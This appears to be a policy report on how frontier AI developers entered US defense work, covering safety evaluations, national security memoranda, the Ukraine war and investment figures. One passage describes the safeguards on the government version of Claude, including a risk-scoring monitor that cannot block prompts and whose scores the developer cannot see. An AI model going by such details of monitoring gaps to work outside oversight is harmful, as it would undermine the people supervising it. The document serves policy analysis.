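Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in the developers' safety frameworks. A developer may commit to showing that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or saying what probability of one is acceptable. Developers also borrow established terms such as "safety case," which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific job in a specific setting. Developers use the term for much more general claims about what a model can or can't do. Military officials who see the familiar term may assume that the usual evidence exists.

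General tests are a poor guide to military use, because each military use is specific. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Testing whether a model refuses to explain warhead design does not establish whether it can translate an intercepted phone call well enough to guide a strike. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Israeli forces have used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that they perform poorly in Arabic.

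The Pentagon's Task Force Lima has been criticized for evaluating general capabilities instead of applying established military methods. A unit designed for rapid experimentation then replaced it. But the Navy's chief information officer said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

Anthropic's nuclear classifier roughly illustrates the gap between the two traditions. It missed about 5% of the artificial queries about weapons. If each miss counted as a failure on demand, the classifier would fall in the loosest of the four engineering levels. The comparison is a little unfair because the classifier is only one of several safeguards, but Anthropic published the classifier's accuracy without saying how many misses would be too many.

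Khlaaf and Myers West show that the developers' tests differ from traditional ones and that people who talk about existential risk have also called for rapid adoption, but they do not show that any official relaxed a requirement because of a warning about catastrophe. In their account, most of the urgency comes from rivalry with China, while the catastrophic-risk framing is mainly the source of the tests used in place of traditional ones.

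Khlaaf and Myers West quote Vice President JD Vance, who said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". An administration with that view hardly needs fears of extinction to speed up military adoption. They reply that developers had made "safety" sound speculative, which helped politicians dismiss it even when it meant keeping a power plant running.

### Predictions that help to fulfil themselves

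In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), Leicht worried that predicting the "securitisation" of AI was also helping to bring it about. He uses the term for the movement of AI, or of decisions about it, from civilian and commercial hands into the national-security world.

Two essays assume that security agencies will soon have a leading role in AI. *Situational Awareness* (2024) treated the nationalization of advanced AI as inevitable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed a form of deterrence modeled on mutually assured destruction, in which the great powers would threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to build a destabilizing superintelligence. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, a leading advocate of AI safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI.

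In Leicht's account, people's reactions to predictions that the security agencies will get involved do much to bring that involvement about. Influential figures make the prediction. Policy researchers want to be ready, so they stop asking whether the agencies should be involved and start asking how to do it well. They recast their own proposals in terms of security, and money and official attention follow. By the time anyone objects, the agencies' involvement looks inevitable.

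Leicht also suggests why people might make the prediction without being certain of it. Leading developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, since a start-up would struggle to displace an established defense contractor. Companies could also impress their investors by selling AI to the military. The only motive that begins with fear of the technology is safety advocates' hope that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product might agree to make a strategic one safer.

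Leicht didn't think the prophecy had come true yet. Defense contracts for AI were a tiny part of the military budget, and Trump had presented OpenAI's Stargate project almost entirely in civilian terms. Private investors were already paying for better models, so the government had little reason to take over. A few months later, the Pentagon signed its four prototype agreements with developers. The small sums it initially committed still fit his description of exploratory spending fairly well.

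His theory is difficult to test, because a self-fulfilling prediction looks much like a correct one. If AI is becoming important to national security, people will predict government involvement and governments will get involved, even if officials never read the predictions. Leicht admits that he may have underestimated how much AI matters to security. His two example essays also appeared too late to have started developers' move toward defense work, though they may have made later contracts seem more natural. OpenAI deleted its military ban five months before *Situational Awareness* appeared, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all loosened their rules before *Superintelligence Strategy*.

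### Testing for danger and supplying a war

The NNSA tested whether Claude would help a stranger build a bomb, which was not military work in the ordinary sense. The tests led to a tool for catching people who try to use Claude this way. Anthropic planned to share its approach with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so it was not keeping the method to itself to gain an advantage in defense sales. A developer that avoided all contact with security agencies would have had to guess whether its model was dangerous.

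Fear of what models might do also limited what Anthropic was willing to supply. Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare, saying that it had not trained or tested Claude for that use and did not trust the model to work reliably. This is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West ask for, because it is a judgment about a specific use. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance rests more on civil liberties.

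Anthropic's usage limits left room for a great deal of military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that by January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic also had less technical control over Claude Gov than over its public service, so its limits on military users depended mainly on the contract. Safeguards on the public service can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

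### Mythos and the export controls of June 2026

Testing a model's cyber abilities can lead to supplying the model to the government much more easily than testing its nuclear knowledge can. If the NNSA finds that a model can provide information about warheads, the agency has learned nothing new about warheads, and the obvious response is to block the answer. If an intelligence agency finds that a model can break into computers, it may want to use the model as well as keep it from others.

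In April 2026, Anthropic gave a preview version of Claude Mythos to only about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework for the government and industry to evaluate frontier models. A week later, Anthropic worked with the government to release Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It also released Fable 5, a similar model with protections for general use, to the public.

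Harris and Cho report that on 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to keep both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers, presumably because it couldn't quickly sort users by nationality. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made the models available again.

The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* presents the episode as the company's warnings being turned against it. The warnings may well have influenced the decision, but the government had worked with Anthropic on the release of Mythos 5, so it could also have formed its own view of the danger.

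Throughout this period, the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, but other parts of the government still wanted them. The Next Web, citing The New York Times, reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to keep using an advanced Anthropic model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so this was an exception to the department's own blacklisting of the company. The reported reason was a shortage of the chips needed to run frontier models on classified networks. In August, the California court noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts".

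The Energy Department's relationship with Anthropic was less secure. After Trump's February order, the department reviewed all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. The review may have included the nuclear testing as well as Livermore's use of Claude. A dispute over military terms could therefore have endangered safety work that did not depend on those terms.

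The Mythos episode is good evidence that a model's dangerous ability attracts security agencies, even when the government is in open conflict with the developer. It is much weaker evidence of how Anthropic entered defense work, because the company had been supplying classified networks for almost two years before it released Mythos.

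## The October 2024 National Security Memorandum

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), which instructs federal agencies. In it, he appealed both to the dangers of AI and to rivalry with other states. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, Shaw (2025) counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies, but noted that its AI safety provisions placed no mandatory duties on private companies. If the memorandum drew developers into defense work, it probably did so by making the government easier to do business with or by making the work more respectable.

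### Orders and deadlines

Biden expressed most of his deadlines as a number of days, so the table converts the main ones into dates. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies.

| Group | Order | Who had to do it | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Set up a working group on buying AI | Pentagon and ODNI | 23 November 2024 |
| Adoption | Study joint development and use of AI with allies | Pentagon | 23 March 2025 |
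| Adoption | Issue rules on managing the risks of AI | Departments using AI for national security | 22 April 2025 |
| Adoption | Recommend changes to procurement rules | The working group | 22 May 2025 |
| Testing | Build the capacity for classified tests of cyberattack abilities | NSA | 21 February 2025 |
| Testing | Complete first evaluations of a model's nuclear knowledge | Energy Department | 22 April 2025 |
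| Testing | Seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 |
| Testing | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | 22 May 2025 |
| Protection | Review whether intelligence priorities cover foreign threats to American AI | National Security Council staff and ODNI | 22 January 2025 |
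| Protection | List weak points in the AI supply chain and how foreigners could disrupt them | ODNI | 22 April 2025 |
| Protection | Consider foreign access to AI secrets when reviewing investments | Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | No date |

The adoption orders mostly concerned procedure. The public text did not require any agency to buy a particular model and provided no new money, although a classified annex may have gone further. Agencies also had to speed up the approval of AI for "national security systems", the government computers used for intelligence, military command and classified work. That order had no deadline, but it could have mattered more to developers than the others.

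Most of the deadlines also fell after Biden left office. Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025, so Biden's officials were responsible only for tasks due within about two months of signing, such as forming committees and appointing chief AI officers.

### Bringing in firms new to defense

Biden's procurement orders addressed a problem AI companies had complained about for years. The working group had to recommend ways to speed up AI purchases and simplify the process so that companies "without experienced contracting teams" could compete. It also had to look for ways to give more weight to bidders' technical ability, share models between agencies, and measure the safety of AI systems. The Pentagon and ODNI were to keep talking to AI companies, defense firms and investors about new technology.

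Several steps separated these orders from an actual contract. The working group would send its recommendations to the council that oversees the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rulebook for purchases. The council was then required only to "consider" proposing amendments. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, credits the White House with identifying the right barriers but adds that agencies had long known about them and had struggled to remove them.

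Frontier developers also needed this reform less than smaller firms did, because OpenAI and Anthropic could already reach agencies through Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir.

### What agencies could not do with AI

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set limits on the agencies' own use of AI. They could not use it to:

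- track or target people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, such as free speech;
- work out someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports based only on AI output without a clear warning;
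- remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Other uses were "high-impact", which meant that agencies could go ahead if they took precautions. Suppose an intelligence agency wanted a frontier model to identify possible terrorists from travel records. The result could affect people's safety or liberty, so from April 2025 the agency would have had to take several steps before using it:

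1. Compare the expected benefits with the risks, and check that AI was better suited to the task than the alternatives.
2. Assess the quality of the data. If the developer would not share its training data, the agency needed a sufficient description of it.
3. Test the system under realistic conditions.
4. Have it evaluated, where practicable, by an authority that had not helped to develop it.
5. Train the operators and decide who was accountable for the resulting decisions.

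The agency would then have to keep monitoring the system. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these precautions for up to a year at a time, for instance if the precaution would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the head of the department within three days. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had to publish how many waivers they had granted.

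In its report on the signing, Stars and Stripes (2024) mentioned mass surveillance and lethal autonomous devices among the possible dangers of government AI. The framework banned neither outright. It prohibited tracking people solely for exercising their rights, and it left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon directive. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was over these two subjects, so even full compliance with the framework would not have settled it.

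### Were the limits binding?

Critics of the framework could point to several weaknesses. Some of its bans covered only "unlawful" conduct, which was already forbidden. Under a footnote, the framework gave nobody a right they could enforce in court. Officials inside an agency would usually decide whether its precautions were good enough, and secrecy would make their decisions hard to check. A later president could cancel the framework without asking Congress.

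Officials were under orders to follow the limits. They could waive the precautions for high-impact uses, but not the prohibitions. However, only the executive branch could enforce the limits, so they offered little protection if it no longer wanted to.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the safety rules mainly as a way to speed up adoption. In the speech quoted by CSIS, he argued that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that agencies would experiment more if they could trust the technology. CSIS added that officials often avoid new tools because they fear breaking a rule they don't know about, so a clear list of forbidden uses could make them more willing to try the rest.

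This is a reasonable defense of having rules, but it doesn't answer the complaint about enforcement. It also gave anyone who came to see the precautions as slowing adoption a reason to drop them.

### Two dangers in one document

The memorandum's case for adopting AI rests mostly on rivalry with other countries. The White House warned that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it does not act quickly and work with industry. The same worry justified easier visas for AI specialists, faster permits for data centers and power lines, and more counterintelligence work to stop foreign states from stealing American models. The text never mentions China, but CSIS considered China by far the most formidable of the competitors Biden had in mind. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, took the memorandum as a sign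 that the administration was serious about the danger of losing a global AI race.

The catastrophic-risk framing appears mainly in the orders on testing. The AI Safety Institute was to examine whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, behave maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The memorandum responded to these risks with tests and guidance, but set no mandatory limit on what companies could build. RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024) noted that agencies had to consider how to prevent others from mistaking classified evaluations for weapons development.

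The two arguments also overlap. The White House described testing as essential to "preserving United States AI leadership", so it justified a precaution against the technology partly as a way to compete with rivals. Many of the framework's restrictions addressed a third concern, separate from both arguments, that the government might use AI to discriminate against its own people or suppress dissent.

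The government invited developers to become its suppliers because of the rivalry, and to let it test their models over concerns about catastrophic risk. Sullivan wanted developers to do more to supply the government. He worried that America could have the best team and still lose "because we didn't put it on the field".

In securitization theory's terms, Biden had accepted AI as a security matter, but most of the measures he ordered were routine administrative steps. Officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had inspired the memorandum, including NSC-68 of 1950, which recommended a massive arms buildup. Biden ordered nothing on that scale and did not compel any developer to work for the government.

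### Did it move the companies?

Much of the shift had happened before the memorandum was issued on 24 October 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had loosened their rules and agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test their models, and Anthropic, by its own account, was already supporting the military on classified networks. Biden's order that the institute seek tests of at least two models largely confirmed an existing arrangement. According to CSIS, a senior official called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the institute. That description also suggests that the memorandum gave official standing to work already under way.

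Several more steps followed within about six months.

| Step | Time after signing | How the memorandum might have helped | Why it might have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta opens Llama to defense agencies | 11 days | Official encouragement to work with industry | Several of the partners were already working with Llama |
| Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announce their partnership | 14 days | Faster approval of AI for sensitive systems | Anthropic dates its classified work to June 2024 |
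| OpenAI and Anduril announce their drone-defense project | 41 days | Official encouragement to work with industry | OpenAI was already looking for military customers |
| Google drops its weapons pledge | Over three months | Agreement in Washington that AI was a security matter | Biden had left office and his AI policies were under review |
| Palantir adds Claude to FedStart | About six months | Faster approval of AI for sensitive systems | It extended the November partnership |

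The first two gaps are so short that the companies had almost certainly begun negotiating before Biden signed. OpenAI and Anduril could have started afterward, but 41 days would be a short time to agree on combining their technology and training models on military data.

The best evidence of the memorandum's influence would be an executive or official crediting it with making a deal possible. OpenAI's statement on national-security work, published the same day as the memorandum, comes closest. The company may have found military work easier to defend with a Democratic president's endorsement and a set of rules on civil liberties. But that would better explain how OpenAI presented the work than why it wanted it. The main purposes companies gave for the other steps, such as stopping drones or processing large amounts of data, didn't depend on the memorandum.

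Developers could also have changed their rules before the memorandum existed because they expected defense agencies to want their models soon. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for the memorandum, and OpenAI deleted its ban ten weeks after that order. In June 2024, a White House official, Maher Bitar, said that the document would address "many audiences at once". But OpenAI pointed to its existing work with DARPA to explain its change.

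The memorandum may have encouraged Pentagon officials to seek out developers, but it did not create the type of agreement used for the big Pentagon deals of June and July 2025. Prototype agreements were already available under the existing procurement rules. The working group's recommendations were due on 22 May 2025, less than four weeks before OpenAI signed, so even if the group met its deadline, the council could hardly have rewritten those rules in time.

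The memorandum's main effect on developers was probably to confirm that the customers they were already pursuing would want their products and that the White House approved of the sales.

### From Biden's memorandum to Trump's

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, which had called for the memorandum, but the memorandum stayed in place. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, said that Trump's replacement order would require a review of the memorandum too. Shaw expected Trump to cut the passages on bias and discrimination but keep or expand those on foreign threats and infrastructure. Later in 2025, a speaker on a Just Security podcast noted that the memorandum was still in place "so far".

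Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework with its list of prohibited uses. By then, Biden's orders had formally been in force for more than 19 months, and every deadline in the table had passed.

Outsiders can't easily judge how many of those deadlines the agencies met, because the agencies had to report many of the results to the president or to each other rather than to the public. The clearest public evidence comes from testing AI models for nuclear risks, where Energy Department specialists helped Anthropic build a classifier, but their partnership began before Biden's memorandum.

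Trump kept the aim of faster adoption and made it more urgent. Agencies had until 3 October 2026 to update their purchasing so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. They also had to help willing companies protect their technology, including by sharing intelligence on threats and helping to vet staff. One new concern was "distillation", in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one.

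He dropped or changed other parts. His memorandum contains nothing like Biden's orders on visas for foreign specialists or Biden's plan to promote international norms. It forbids unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias in general terms, and leaves detailed rules to a policy due by 3 September 2026. It does not repeat the specific ban on removing people from nuclear decisions, though other policies may still cover that.

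Testing moved closer to the security agencies. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, contrasts Biden's reliance on a civilian standards body with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house and make reliability a condition of contracts (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). But Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which covers models' cyber abilities, kept voluntary testing (Fudan University, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration*, 2026).

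The administration's main public complaint, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), was that Biden's "outdated" memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. The charge about vendors doesn't fit the memorandum's text, in which Biden asked for a competitive market and a wide range of AI systems. It fits events somewhat better, since Anthropic had few or no rivals on classified networks for a time.

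Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" and found the emphasis on accountable commanders consistent with Biden's approach, though he doubted that everyone would trust Trump's White House to apply it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, accused Trump of paying lip service to constitutional rights. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Klare saw the two June directives as more cautious, but he was comparing them with Trump's earlier hands-off policy, not with Biden's.

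The biggest change for developers limits their control over systems they have sold. Trump ordered agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could disable or degrade a system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, including subcontractors. Nguyen and Horowitz both link these terms to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing and sharing threat intelligence, so the government could still test the models of a developer that had lost its military customers.

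## The war in Ukraine and the growth of defense technology investment

Before either president issued his memorandum, the war in Ukraine had tested commercial technology in battle. An explanation of the developers' turn to defense can start there, with Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and needs no fear of AI and little talk of China:

1. Commercial satellites, software and drones prove useful in the war.
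2. Governments spend more on defense and on new technology.
3. Investors who used to avoid defense drop their restrictions.
4. Defense start-ups grow on the new money.
5. Engineers begin to see defense work as respectable.
6. Frontier AI developers follow.

The evidence gets thinner toward the end of this chain, which is the part that concerns companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Commercial technology in battle

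SpaceX switched on its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine within days of the invasion, after a public appeal from a Ukrainian minister. Ukrainian troops came to depend on it to communicate and operate drones. Microsoft helped defend government networks against Russian cyberattacks, and Microsoft and Amazon helped Ukraine move government data to cloud servers abroad. Palantir supplied software that combines satellite images and other data to help commanders find targets. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, later claimed the company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine.

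The war also showed that a private supplier can refuse a request from a military that depends on it. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russia's fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In 2026, the Pentagon had a similar worry about depending on Anthropic.

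Chatham House cites reports that Ukrainian companies' AI and drone systems routinely outperform those of Western firms, many of which use the war to study their own products. Ukrainian specialists have since helped Gulf states and the American military defend themselves against Iranian drones.

Little of this depended on large language models like those OpenAI and Anthropic sell. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after the invasion, and a cheap attack drone needs a camera, a radio link and perhaps some image recognition, but no language model. The war was strong evidence for the military value of commercial technology in general, but much weaker evidence for the value of large language models.

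### Government budgets

Chatham House puts the EU's combined defense spending at about €381 billion in 2025, nearly double what it was a decade earlier. Some of that rise came before 2022, in response to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014.

In the United States, the clearest change was in the budget of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for dealing with Silicon Valley. Its funding rose from $191 million in fiscal year 2023 to $983 million in 2024, according to *Vertical Snapshot*, a report for the investment-data company PitchBook (Javaheri, 2024). The Pentagon also set aside $500 million for Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. The war in Ukraine had shown the value of cheap, expendable drones, but the Pentagon's stated purpose for Replicator was to counter China's military expansion.

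### What the $355 million and $4.6 billion measure

The best-known evidence of a rush of Pentagon money into AI is the jump in federal AI contracts from $355 million to $4.6 billion. The figures come from *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), a Brookings study of contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their description. The $355 million covers 472 contracts from the five years to August 2022, and the $4.6 billion covers 489 new contracts from the following year, though news summaries tend to present both numbers as annual totals.

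Comparing a five-year total with a one-year total understates how fast the yearly amount grew. But both totals add up contract ceilings, which the study calls potential value. The money that agencies had committed rose from $261 million to $675 million. About $4.1 billion of the $4.6 billion, or roughly nine-tenths, comes from 226 contracts with a ceiling of $15 million each and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million each. Agencies hadn't yet committed any money to these contracts.

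There are other reasons to treat the figures as rough:

- The dates are uncertain. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, end the first period in January 2022 and the second in September 2023, so the second would cover about 20 months.
- The starting figure may be too low. The first study in the series, Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, found more than $1 billion in a single category of contracts over five years.
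- The search may have caught some contracts because of the supplier's name. AI Solutions and AI Signal Research were among the most frequent suppliers in the early data.

The Pentagon's interest was growing. TIME, citing the same research, reports that the department's committed funds rose from $190 million to $557 million. By March 2026, according to Denford and colleagues, the latest batch of federal contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, almost 99% of it from the Pentagon, with $7.2 billion committed.

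It is harder to say how much of this the war caused. Larson and colleagues link the increase to competition from other countries and China's lead in AI activities, and don't mention Ukraine. ChatGPT was also released during their second period, which gave officials a new reason to mention AI in contracts. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) counted 83 open-ended Pentagon contracts for generative AI work, each potentially worth $4 million to $60 million, in addition to Palantir's contract for the Maven system.

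### Venture investment by year

The totals in Javaheri (2025), in *Vertical Snapshot*, do not show investment starting to rise in 2022, which suggests that the war did not set off an investment boom by itself.

| Year | Venture investment in defense technology | Number of deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $17.9 billion | 735 |
| 2020 | $20.7 billion | 756 |
| 2021 | $50.9 billion | 1,037 |
| 2022 | $34.1 billion | 869 |
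| 2023 | $28.1 billion | 686 |
| 2024 | $37.9 billion | 804 |

Investment peaked in 2021, the year before the invasion, and then fell for two years. But 2021 was an exceptional year for venture capital of all kinds, and defense investment might have fallen further without the war. European figures support this reading. Science|Business reports that investment in European defense, security and resilience companies rose 30% in two years, to $5.2 billion in 2024, while the overall venture market shrank by 45%.

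The totals also depend heavily on what counts as defense. PitchBook includes "dual-use" companies, whose products have both civilian and military uses, and its definition is broad enough to cover batteries, biotechnology and semiconductors. In the year before its July 2024 report, renewable energy was the largest segment. Javaheri (2023) conceded in an earlier edition, *Vertical Snapshot*, that the top segments were "not necessarily about defense". S&P Global's *Rise in defense sector funding defies broader venture capital slump* (2024) used a much narrower definition and found $2.2 billion for 2023, less than a tenth of PitchBook's total. It found nearly $2.6 billion for the first eight months of 2024, but $1.5 billion of that came from a single funding round for Anduril.

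The clear boom came later, in 2025. According to Defense News' *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026), PitchBook counted $49.1 billion in funding that year, up from $27.2 billion in 2024, while the research firm CB Insights counted $17.9 billion, up from $7.3 billion. PitchBook had earlier put 2024 at $37.9 billion, so its new figures don't continue the series in the table. American companies received $14.2 billion of the CB Insights total for 2025, and European companies received $2.48 billion.

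Growth continued in 2026. *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (Tech.eu, 2026) reports that defense technology took 11.1% of European venture investment. *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that investors worldwide put in $37.9 billion from July to September. But Defence Online (2026), also citing PitchBook, gives $12.3 billion for the first half of the year. Garfinkle's figures imply about $17 billion for the second quarter, so the two articles can't be using the same definition.

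The war's influence is easiest to see in smaller categories of investment. Investment in counter-drone technology rose from $21.2 million in 2023 to $59.8 million in 2024 and $324.9 million in the first half of 2025, according to Javaheri.

### Why investors changed their minds

Many funds had avoided weapons on principle, or because their own investors required it. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) reports that ethical-investment rules in the 2010s often put arms makers on the same exclusion lists as gambling and tobacco. The invasion made it easier to argue in Europe that funding the defense of democracy was itself responsible investment. Before 2022, Europe had eight specialist defense funds, by Resilience Media's count. Investors launched another six in 2023 and ten in 2024.

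James Cross of Franklin Venture Partners told S&P Global that the war in Ukraine was a turning point because it convinced more venture firms to invest in weapons and showed how quickly weapons were changing. Jason Saltzman of CB Insights said much the same to Defense News, adding that mainstream investors had dropped their ethical objections. Both work in or around venture investing, so they are well placed to judge this, but Cross also founded a group that promotes venture capital's role in defense.

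Investors also had financial reasons to back defense companies. Meghan Welch of the consultancy KPMG told S&P Global that venture funds "have to put money to work somehow" and that other technology start-ups were struggling. In November 2026, the investor Mina Faltas told Garfinkle that AI's disruption of the software business had pushed money into defense, energy and robotics, some of it from people with no expertise in those fields. He said it reminded him of the 2021 bubble. The war helps explain why investors came to see defense as acceptable, but not why they had so much money to place.

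There is less evidence about engineers. Javaheri describes former Pentagon officials joining venture firms, including Raj Shah and Michael Brown, who had both led the Defense Innovation Unit. Chatham House contrasts the 2018 protests over Project Maven with the large technology companies that openly take part in it today. These changes among companies and financiers don't show what engineers thought. Staff may have objected less because of Ukraine, or because industry layoffs in 2022 and 2023 made it riskier to object.

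### Did the war move the frontier developers?

OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, almost 23 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The delay was partly because OpenAI had little that an army would want to buy before it released ChatGPT, just over 13 months before the change. But if the timing depended on OpenAI having a popular product, it would make about as much sense had there been no war.

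The investment figures don't support this explanation either. OpenAI changed its rules in January 2024, just after what PitchBook counted as the weakest year for defense venture capital since 2020. Investment had by then fallen for two years. The 2025 boom may have encouraged later contracts, but it can't have caused rule changes that came before it.

Ukraine was not among the main reasons that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta gave for their changes in 2024. Altman's July 2024 article mentioned Vladimir Putin, but for a remark he had made about AI in 2017. The companies could have had the war in mind without mentioning it. But a company motivated mainly by the war would have had good reason to mention it, because helping Ukraine defend itself would have been one of the easiest military purposes to explain to a skeptical employee.

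In his January 2026 essay, Amodei used Ukraine to explain why he would not rule out fully autonomous weapons forever. In February, during the dispute with the Pentagon, he described partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine as vital to defending democracy. By then, Anthropic had been supplying the military for a year and a half. The war seems to have shaped his view of which weapons are acceptable, but that doesn't explain why his company entered the defense market.

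The war could also have influenced AI developers through their partners. Palantir had worked in Ukraine, and Anduril had grown with the demand for drones, so both could tell a developer what soldiers needed and had customers waiting. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had loosened their rules months before they announced these partnerships. Private talks may have started earlier, but the public record suggests that the partners gave already willing developers a way into the market. Microsoft and Amazon, which were closer to OpenAI and Anthropic, had also worked in Ukraine, but both were selling to the Pentagon before the invasion.

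Investors may also have encouraged frontier AI developers to take on defense work. Founders Fund, which helped start Anduril, and Andreessen Horowitz, which also backed it, bought OpenAI shares in 2023. People at these firms believed in defense technology and had a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. They had an opportunity to influence the company, but that doesn't show they did, and a minority shareholder can't usually dictate a usage policy.

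The wider turn to defense was also well under way before the war. The Pentagon opened its Silicon Valley office in 2015. Anduril's founders started the company in 2017, the same year the Pentagon launched Project Maven. PitchBook counted $135.3 billion of investment in defense technology from 2016 to 2022, most of it before the invasion. In 2018 the industry lacked acceptance, as Google discovered, and the war may have increased acceptance more than demand. It probably made military work easier to justify, and it strengthened the companies that later became the developers' partners. OpenAI's cybersecurity project with DARPA, the one military project it named when it changed its rules, didn't need that justification or those partners.

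### The war as an argument

The invasion showed which technologies worked and encouraged governments to buy them. It also gave people a reason to argue that democracies face armed enemies and need better weapons. Saltzman told Defense News that investors had come to present defense as support for democratic values. Phenomenal World links this change of mood to Google's statement that democracies should lead in AI.

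The war's influence is hard to separate from that of the rivalry framing. A developer who accepted the argument that democracies must lead in AI may have done so partly because of Ukraine, even if the argument as written was about China. American planners often combined the two in a similar way, as in Replicator, by applying methods from Ukraine to a possible Asian adversary. Investors did so as well. Javaheri attributes the surge of money into uncrewed ships, from $389.9 million in all of 2024 to $729 million in the second quarter of 2025 alone, to a potential conflict in the Pacific. Russia's invasion had shown that a large state might still try to conquer its neighbor, which probably made warnings about China and Taiwan sound much less hypothetical.

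## What defense work was worth to the companies

The war in Ukraine helped drone makers attract investment. Frontier AI developers already had large civilian businesses, so the Pentagon's 2025 agreements made much less difference to their finances.

### A $200 million ceiling against annual revenue

Anthropic's agreement was for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, so its $200 million ceiling averages $100 million a year. The company's revenue was $787 million in April to June 2025, just before it signed, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts revenue for July to September 2026 at $16.96 billion. The table multiplies each quarter's revenue by four to get an annual rate.

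OpenAI's agreement was originally set to last about a year, but the Pentagon later extended it to two. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its annualized revenue had reached $10 billion.

| Company and date | Annualized revenue | Ceiling per year | Ceiling as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | About $10 billion | $200 million | 2% |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | No audited figure, but well above $10 billion | $100 million | Under 1% |
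| Anthropic, July 2025 | $3.1 billion | $100 million | 3.2% |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | $67.8 billion | $100 million | 0.15% |

By late 2026 the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, so the last row shows only what the agreement would have been worth. Google's parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, and $100 million a year would be about 0.03% of that. The share would have been much larger for xAI, which was then earning far less than the others.

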